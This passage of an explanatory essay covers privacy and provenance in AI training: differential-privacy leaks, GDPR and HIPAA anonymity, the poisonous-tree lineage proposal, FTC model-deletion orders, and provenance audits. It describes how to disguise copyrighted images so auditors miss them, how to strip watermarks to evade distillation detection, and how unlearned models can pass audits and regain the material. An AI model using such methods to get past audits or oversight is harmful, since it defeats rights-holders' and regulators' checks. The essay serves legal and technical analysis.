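With 5,000 patients, differential privacy reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point more than ordinary synthetic data did, because the same noise has less effect on a larger table. But an ε of 10 gives an even weaker privacy guarantee than an ε of 8. With 1,000 patients, an older method that groups values and removes rare rows kept accuracy at 70.5%, higher than either generator did, but it left some patients' privacy poorly protected.

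Differential privacy still makes language models much less useful. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained entirely with differential privacy, at an ε of 2. Google said it was about as useful as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

A mistake in the software can also void the guarantee. Stadler and colleagues tested two published programs at ε = 0.1, which should have kept the attacker's success below about 55%, but it was above 95% for two of the five unusual patients. The programs had read the list of possible categories and the range of each number directly from the real table, without adding noise. A patient with a unique category or the largest hospital bill therefore changed the output in a way the proof did not cover.

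When the researchers supplied this information from elsewhere, most of the leak stopped, but the synthetic data became less accurate. The average accommodation charge was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the real records but above $218,000 in BayNet's synthetic records, because the program had to allow for a much wider range of charges. Using the real ranges fixed most of the error but brought back the leak.

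In Sun and colleagues' tests, differential privacy reduced the average AUC of the best attacks on a trained language model from 0.80 to 0.59. But it removed more of the measured leakage from random records than from unusual ones, and a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage. Which records were vulnerable also depended on the generator, so a hospital can't simply find them in advance and leave them out.

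These remaining leaks may be smaller than they look. The researchers scored records in 32 ways and reported whichever worked best in each test, which would tend to produce an AUC above 0.5 even if nothing leaked. The AUC also did not fall consistently as the researchers reduced ε from 4 to 0.5. The much larger drop from the unprotected model to the protected ones is harder to explain by chance.

### When European privacy law stops applying

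A European hospital can't avoid the GDPR just by generating synthetic records. Training the generator uses real patients' data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it, such as consent or a law that permits research. The GDPR stops applying only to the synthetic records, and only if they are anonymous. Under the regulation, they are anonymous if nobody could identify a person from them by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology.

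European regulators traditionally check whether someone could isolate a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. Ganev and De Cristofaro match these risks to known attacks and argue that synthetic data alone does not prevent them, while differential privacy can in suitable circumstances. One objection is that the attacker in most of these experiments already has the patient's full record, which few real attackers do. This objection is fair for a general hospital but weaker for a clinic whose name reveals its patients' diagnosis. The law does not set an AUC or ε at which data becomes anonymous.

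The generator may also contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's training data from it or obtain that data through queries, even by accident. Regulators should decide this case by case and, as Ganev and De Cristofaro point out, should consider attackers with direct access to the model. By this standard, a hospital might be able to publish its synthetic records but not the generator that made them.

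The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully, for example on patient records it had no right to use. If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may make its later use unlawful, and another company that adopts the model is expected to check how the developer made it. Regulators can impose fines and, in some cases, order the developer to delete the model. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, so the earlier violation does not make that operation unlawful.

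This is the closest any of these laws comes to allowing laundering. The developer can still be punished for the training, but the restriction on the data does not carry over to the model, much as Anthropic paid for its pirated books and kept its models. Here, though, the developer must first show that no one's personal data can be recovered from the model. A patient who never agreed to the training may find this unsatisfying, since records like theirs still make the model useful.

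### Whose data is it?

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in EDPS v SRB that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the collapsed Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their data.

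The court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone. If Deloitte could not reasonably identify who wrote the comments, they might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB could identify the commenters, and its duty to inform them applied when it collected their comments, so that duty had to be judged from the SRB's point of view. The court overturned a lower court's ruling in the SRB's favor and sent the case back.

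A hospital therefore still has duties to its patients when it gives their data to someone who can't identify them. If the hospital can match synthetic records to its own files, it may have to tell patients who the recipient is, even if the recipient may treat the records as anonymous.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization that could not reasonably identify the person. EDPB and EDPS (2026) objected that the change went beyond the court's rulings and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that they also opposed letting the Commission decide when coded data stops being personal.

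A compromise text in May deleted the new definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and on 21 October national governments agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the current one. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, adds that the governments want standards for replacing names with codes. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

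Keeping the old definition would not reverse EDPS v SRB, which interpreted that definition. A company that receives synthetic records could still argue that they are anonymous in its hands, but it would have to show this from the facts of its own case, without a new sentence in the law to cite.

### Two routes under HIPAA

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, lets hospitals and insurers create "de-identified" data from patient records without asking the patients. Its privacy rule doesn't restrict the resulting data. Data can qualify as de-identified in two ways.

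| | Safe Harbor | Expert Determination |
|---|---|---|
| What the hospital does | Removes 18 kinds of identifiers, such as names, phone numbers, record numbers and most dates | Has a qualified expert find that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small" and document why |
| Other condition | Must not actually know that what remains could identify someone | Expert must consider other information the recipient could reasonably get |
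| Main advantage | Cheap and predictable | Can keep useful details, such as exact dates |
| Main weakness | Ignores unusual values that are not on the list | Depends on the expert's judgment, with no fixed number for "very small" |

Safe Harbor gives unusual people some protection. For example, it requires hospitals to group everyone aged 90 or over and to remove most geographic details smaller than a state. But its list of identifiers doesn't include hospital charges or illness severity, which exposed the patients in Stadler and colleagues' experiment. The rule was designed for real records with some columns removed, and a synthetic table may contain none of the listed identifiers but still reveal that a patient was in the original data. The same problem arises with written notes. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) says that removing names and other identifiers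 before training reduces leaks from language models but may not eliminate them.

Expert Determination suits synthetic data better than Safe Harbor does, because an expert can consider how the generator works, which attacks it has withstood, and the value of ε. But HIPAA does not specify what evidence is sufficient, so an expert could also approve a table because it passed a distance test. Both routes make it clearer than the GDPR does when the hospital's obligations end, but Safe Harbor does so partly by not requiring an assessment of how much an attacker could learn.

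### What the proof leaves out

Synthetic data is the only one of the four routes where developers can already prove a useful limit on how much of any one input passes through. But the proof covers only what a release reveals about a person because that person's data was used.

The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what the software counts as one person's data. If a patient has ten hospital stays and the software protects each stay separately, the limit on privacy loss for the whole patient is ten times as large, so an ε of 1 becomes 10. VaultGemma's guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens separately, so it is much weaker for a fact about someone that appears in many documents.

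The guarantee also does not replace consent. A hospital might tell a patient who objects that, with ε at 0.1, the synthetic data would look almost the same without her record, so her refusal makes no difference. That is true of any one patient but not of all of them together, since the hospital would have no data if everyone refused. The limit for a group grows with its size. For 10,000 patients with an ε of 0.1 each, it is 1,000, which is effectively no limit. Consent also concerns what people are willing to help with. Someone may agree to cancer research but not to helping an insurer set prices, even if neither the researchers nor the insurer would learn her name.

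Synthetic records can harm a group even when they identify no one. If they show that people in one neighborhood have an unusually high rate of kidney disease, an insurer or employer could use that against everyone who lives there, including people who were never in the data. Differential privacy deliberately allows people to learn such patterns, because medical research also uses them to help people.

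The Havasupai, a small tribe in Arizona, went to court over both problems. Members gave blood samples to Arizona State University from 1990 onward, believing they were for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the work on origins contradicted the tribe's own account of where it came from. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the samples. A perfectly private synthetic copy of the genetic data could have supported much of the same research, and the members would have had the same reasons to object.

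## Rules that follow provenance through a model

A strict lineage test would have helped the Havasupai, because it would have covered a synthetic copy of their genetic data as well as the blood samples. Courts and regulators have seldom applied such a test to AI models. Anthropic kept its models after paying to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and European privacy law stops applying to a model once the model is anonymous. Anyone who wants a restriction to follow material into a model and its successors has to say which models count as descendants and how a court could identify them.

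### The poisonous-tree proposal

American courts exclude evidence that the police got through an illegal search, and often any further evidence it led them to. Lawyers call this further evidence the fruit of the poisonous tree. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat AI models in a similar way, so that developers can't escape copyright by training each new model on the filtered answers of the last. Their rule has five steps:

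1. **Trigger.** A court rules that the training of a first model infringed copyright, either because the developer got the works unlawfully or because the training was not fair use.
2. **Derivation.** A copyright owner shows that a later model is "principally derived" from the first.
3. **Presumption.** The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
4. **Rebuttal.** The developer can show that the model has an independent, lawful lineage, or that it has removed the first model's influence.
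5. **Remedy.** If the developer fails, the court chooses a remedy in proportion to the harm.

A later model is principally derived if its developer started from the first model's parameters, distilled it, merged it with another model, or used its answers for a material part of the training data. If the later model consists of separate specialized components, the taint may cover only those that learned from the first model. A company that fine-tunes a lawfully trained model on its own licensed documents has no presumption to rebut.

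Mukherjee and Chang set no percentage for a "material" part, and influence can shrink quickly along a chain. If each model gets 30% of its training data from the one before, a rough measure of the first model's influence on the fourth is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

If 30% is material, the presumption would apply to the fourth model as fully as to the second.

Under the ordinary federal rule, a presumption only requires the other side to produce some evidence. Mukherjee and Chang would also require the developer to persuade the court, because the developer has the training records. They compare this to patent law, which can require a manufacturer with a secret process to prove that it did not use a patented one. But the patent owner must first show a substantial likelihood of infringement and make a reasonable effort to find out which process the manufacturer used.

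To prove a clean lineage, a developer would hand over a "Provenance Packet" with lists of training data, licenses, and a chart showing which saved versions of the model came from which. If the documents did not settle the matter, a neutral expert could test the model confidentially. A court could then disable a tainted component, keep the model off the market for as long as lawful development would have taken, or award royalties or profits. It would order a model's destruction only in exceptional cases, such as willful and continuing infringement. The New York Times and Ziff Davis have already asked courts to destroy OpenAI's models.

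The trigger would rarely operate, because a company can avoid a final ruling by settling, as Anthropic did. Mukherjee and Chang's main example of a trigger is Thomson Reuters v. Ross, but ROSS closed in 2021, so it is hard to see which later models that ruling would apply to. The trigger also depends on the law of the country where the copying happened, so a developer could train its first model in a country with generous copyright exceptions.

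The argument for shifting the burden of proof is strongest when one company made every model in the chain. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi, but it presumably can't inspect Moonshot's training records, let alone those of any American company whose answers Moonshot may have used. Thinking Machines also couldn't have argued fair use in a case about another company's first model.

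### Lemley's warning

*The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (Lemley, 2017) compares how branches of American law treat a product that doesn't itself infringe but was made with the help of an infringement. Trade secret law goes furthest in restricting such products. In Smith v. Dravo, a court held a company liable partly because it had used a rival's secret designs to make its own design different. If someone steals a secret a year before its owner would have made it public, a court may keep the thief's product off the market for a year.

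Patent courts will not block such a product, but they may base damages on its value. One jury ordered DuPont to pay Monsanto $1 billion for using Monsanto's patented soybeans in research, although DuPont had not yet brought a product to market. Copyright courts generally leave the finished product alone.

Lemley thinks trade secret law is broadly right to extend an owner's rights to later products, because people usually steal secrets deliberately and out of sight. In other fields, Lemley would extend those rights only if the infringement was willful and would probably have gone undetected or unremedied. Even then, Lemley would let someone who added a lot of value keep selling the new product and pay the owner for the owner's contribution to it.

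A developer that knowingly trained on pirated books may meet both of Lemley's conditions. But a general-purpose model also contains a huge amount that no single author contributed. Under Lemley's approach, authors would therefore probably get money but not the power to have the model withdrawn, which is roughly what they got in Anthropic's settlement.

Mukherjee and Chang reply that this approach is unworkable for chains of models because intent is hard to establish when automated systems pass data from one model to the next, infringement becomes very hard to detect, and nobody can measure how much one source contributed. But Lemley already treats difficulty of detection as a reason for stronger remedies. The point about intent is overstated, since somebody at a company decides to train on another model's answers. Measuring contribution is a real problem, but Mukherjee and Chang's own rule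 doesn't avoid it, because a court that awards a share of the profits still has to work out how much of them came from the infringement.

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has come closest to a working lineage rule by making companies delete models as well as the data used to build them.

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
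| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook users' data | The data and any algorithms that came from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Face recognition without the promised consent, and keeping photos it had promised to delete | Photos from deactivated accounts, some face data, and all models built on users' faces |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms built on it |
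| Rite Aid | 2023 | Using face recognition in its shops without reasonable safeguards | The images and any models built on them |

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum covers any model developed "in whole or in part" using the faces of people who used its photo app. This is much broader than "principally derived" because even a small contribution is enough. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the models and confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so. It also had to delete the numerical descriptions of users' faces, but could keep those of people who consented by the deadline. The order made no such exception for models, probably because nobody could separate the contributions of consenting users from the rest in a trained model.

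Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called requiring companies to delete technology built on "ill-gotten data" an "important course correction", because the commission had previously let them keep it. CyberScoop reports that experts consider deletion effective because it imposes significant costs on a company's business model.

The orders cover less once a model has left the company. Everalbum's order binds Everalbum, its successors and people who knowingly act with it, but not an unrelated developer who trained a new model on its software's output. Rite Aid also had to instruct vendors and others who had received customers' images to delete them, as Law360 explains. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could require deletion by a company that contested it.

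Everalbum's order lasts until at least 2041, but the FTC has become less willing to demand deletion in new cases. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but that all options were still available. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required neither payment nor deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either.

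In 2014, OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai, in breach of its own privacy policy. Some Democrats criticized the settlement as too weak. On 7 April, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Public pressure may therefore have led Clarifai to delete a model that the settlement didn't cover. But Clarifai had received the photos 12 years earlier, and it may have lost little by deleting a model that old.

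### Training summaries and inventories

The FTC could define the tainted models by reference to one company's app, but a court dealing with several companies would need records that connect their models.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Companies use the European Commission's template to list large public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most scraped material, and the AI models that generated any synthetic data. Naming those AI models would help most in tracing a model's lineage, but a company that collected Claude's answers through fake accounts has a reason not to name Claude.

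Mukherjee and Chang point out that developers may write the summary as a narrative, so a novelist could not use it to trace one book through several models. They would use the summary mainly to check the more detailed records that a developer hands over in court.

Software companies already keep software bills of materials, which list the parts of a program. Tools such as FOSSology and Black Duck can trace the parts' licenses and warn about conflicts, because programmers declare those parts in standard files. Jewitt and colleagues explain that these tools can't trace an AI model the same way, because its training data is listed only in optional tags on Hugging Face.

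Few publishers fill in these tags. Even with a complete inventory, it would often be unclear which license applies, because 74.7% of datasets and 65.0% of models on the site have no recognizable license tag.

Mukherjee and Chang want developers to record a cryptographic hash of each dataset. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single letter in the file produces a different code. If a developer registers the hashes before training, an auditor can later confirm that the files have not changed. But the auditor cannot tell from the hashes whether the developer also trained on an unregistered dataset, and repeating the training to check would be far too expensive for most lawsuits.

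### Pictures that hide other pictures

Even an auditor with the whole dataset can miss copyrighted material. In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) made training images that looked nothing like the copyrighted pictures hidden in them. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a program called an encoder to compress each picture into a smaller set of numbers, and the model learns from those numbers. Two pictures can look very different but have almost the same compressed version.

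To hide a protected picture c, the researchers started with a harmless picture b and gradually changed its pixels. They were looking for a picture x that made the following sum as small as possible:

α · D₁(b, x) + D₂(E(c), E(x)).

Here D₁ measures how different x looks from the harmless picture, E is the encoder, and D₂ measures how far apart the compressed versions of c and x are. The number α sets the balance. If it is too small, the protected picture may show through, and if it is too large, the model may not learn the hidden picture.

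In one experiment, researchers hid the letter A in photos of a water bottle. They gave only these photos to a tool that trains an image generator on a new concept from a few examples, and the generator then produced the letter A. They also hid van Gogh's sunflowers in simple sketches of houses and the style of *The Starry Night* in pictures that looked like watercolors.

The sunflowers were harder to hide because the method failed on a plain white background, so the sketches needed a blurred version of the original painting behind them. The disguised pictures made up the whole training set in these experiments. Lu and colleagues leave open how many a developer would need in a much larger training set, so the results are not yet evidence that anyone could hide a whole library of photographs.

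An auditor can also detect the disguise by running every training picture through the encoder and looking for compressed versions close to that of the protected picture. Running a suspicious one through the matching decoder then reveals the disguised content. But the auditor needs the dataset, the encoder, and a particular picture to look for. Subliminal learning is harder to audit because no decoder can recover a trait, such as a preference for owls, from a list of numbers.

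### Traces in the finished model

Researchers can also look in the later model itself for signs that it was derived from an earlier one. One method relies on a watermark in the teacher's answers. For each word, the teacher's software uses a secret key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a student trained on enough of these answers picks up the same preference.

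Suppose half the words in ordinary text are green, and a suspected student writes 10,000 words, of which 5,200 are green. The usual way to judge this is to divide the excess by the typical size of random variation:

z = (5,200 − 5,000) / √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.

Chance alone would produce a score this high only about three times in 100,000.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected such traces even when only 5% of a student's training text was watermarked. With access to the student's parameters, they got a result that had less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of occurring by chance. But *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a determined company can remove the traces by rewording the answers before training, or by correcting the student's word choices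 afterward with little loss of what the student learned.

A watermark also does little for authors under the poisonous-tree proposal. It helps only if the teacher's developer added it and supplies the key, and that developer is the company a court has just found to have infringed copyright.

Other tests do not need a watermark. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the parameters of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' answers. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived ones, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived.

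These tests work best on models that started from another model's parameters. Moonshot and Alibaba start from their own base models, so even if they trained on Claude's answers, comparing parameters should show that their models are independent of Claude. Distillation, which is central to Mukherjee and Chang's concern, is harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning when there is no watermark.

### How often a flag is right

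False alarms are a problem here, as they are when a company looks for distillers among its customers. Suppose a test catches 90% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and that 5% of all models are derived. Of 1,000 models, 50 are derived and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags an average of 9.5 of the other 950. The share of flags that are right is

45 / (45 + 9.5) ≈ 83%.

About one in six flagged developers has therefore done nothing to justify the suspicion. This fraction depends heavily on the share of models that are derived.

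| Share of models that are derived | Correct flags per 1,000 models | Wrong flags per 1,000 models | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 5% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 20% | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 50% | 450 | 5 | 99% |

In most American civil cases, a plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. A flag would meet that standard for derivation if 5% of the models tested were derived, but not if only 1% were. The weight of a flag therefore depends on how the copyright owner chose which models to test. The share of derived models is probably high among those tested because a former employee described how the company trained them. It may not be high if someone tests every model on Hugging Face and sues whoever is flagged.

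An 83% chance that a flag is right is a good reason to make a developer produce its training records, but a weaker reason to make it prove its innocence, because a small company that was flagged by mistake and kept poor records would lose. Companies that launder deliberately can also learn to evade the test. If the test caught only 30% of derived models, it would make 15 correct flags and still make 9.5 wrong ones, so only 61% of its flags would be right.

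Lowering the rate of false alarms would help more than catching more derived models. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which watermark tests can reach under good conditions, the 45 correct flags would come with about 0.01 wrong ones on average. A court could then shift the full burden of proof with much less risk to honest developers. But a flag would still prove only that one model came from another, not that the first developer broke the law.

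### Repairing a model

A developer that can't prove a clean lineage could try to repair the model. The surest way is to retrain it from scratch without the infringing material or anything derived from it. A cheaper way is unlearning, which means adjusting the trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Mukherjee and Chang would accept either if independent auditors verified the result. They would not let a developer rely on membership inference tests alone, because these are sometimes wrong.

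Unlearning often suppresses information without removing it. *Does your LLM truly unlearn?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, and found that the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the parameters less precisely, a routine way to make models smaller, raised the figure to 83%. The unlearning methods change each parameter only slightly, so rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5. A model could therefore pass an audit and regain the material when a customer compresses it.

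*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more durable repair. The developer first applies unlearning, then trains a fresh or partly scrambled model on the repaired model's answers. In the paper's experiments, the new model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. But the repair uses distillation, which Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat with suspicion. Under their rule, courts would presume that the new model is tainted until its developer proved that the repair had worked.

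The developer pays for all of this under an FTC order, which seems fair when the same company misused the data. Under the poisonous-tree proposal, someone who never copied a book could have to pay. A startup that fine-tuned an open model usually has neither the original training data nor the money to train a replacement. It would have to switch to another model and repeat its own work. It probably couldn't recover the cost from the first developer either, because common open licenses such as MIT and Apache provide the material without warranty.

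Mukherjee and Chang accept that large companies may find compliance easier. They expect standard tools and certified datasets to reduce the cost, and would let courts reduce damages for innocent developers. They compare their rule to the court rulings against Napster, a music-sharing service, after which licensed streaming grew. Developers planning a new model could likewise pay for training data. A company that already depends on a tainted model has fewer options, and Lemley's preferred remedy, payment rather than withdrawal, would do it less harm.
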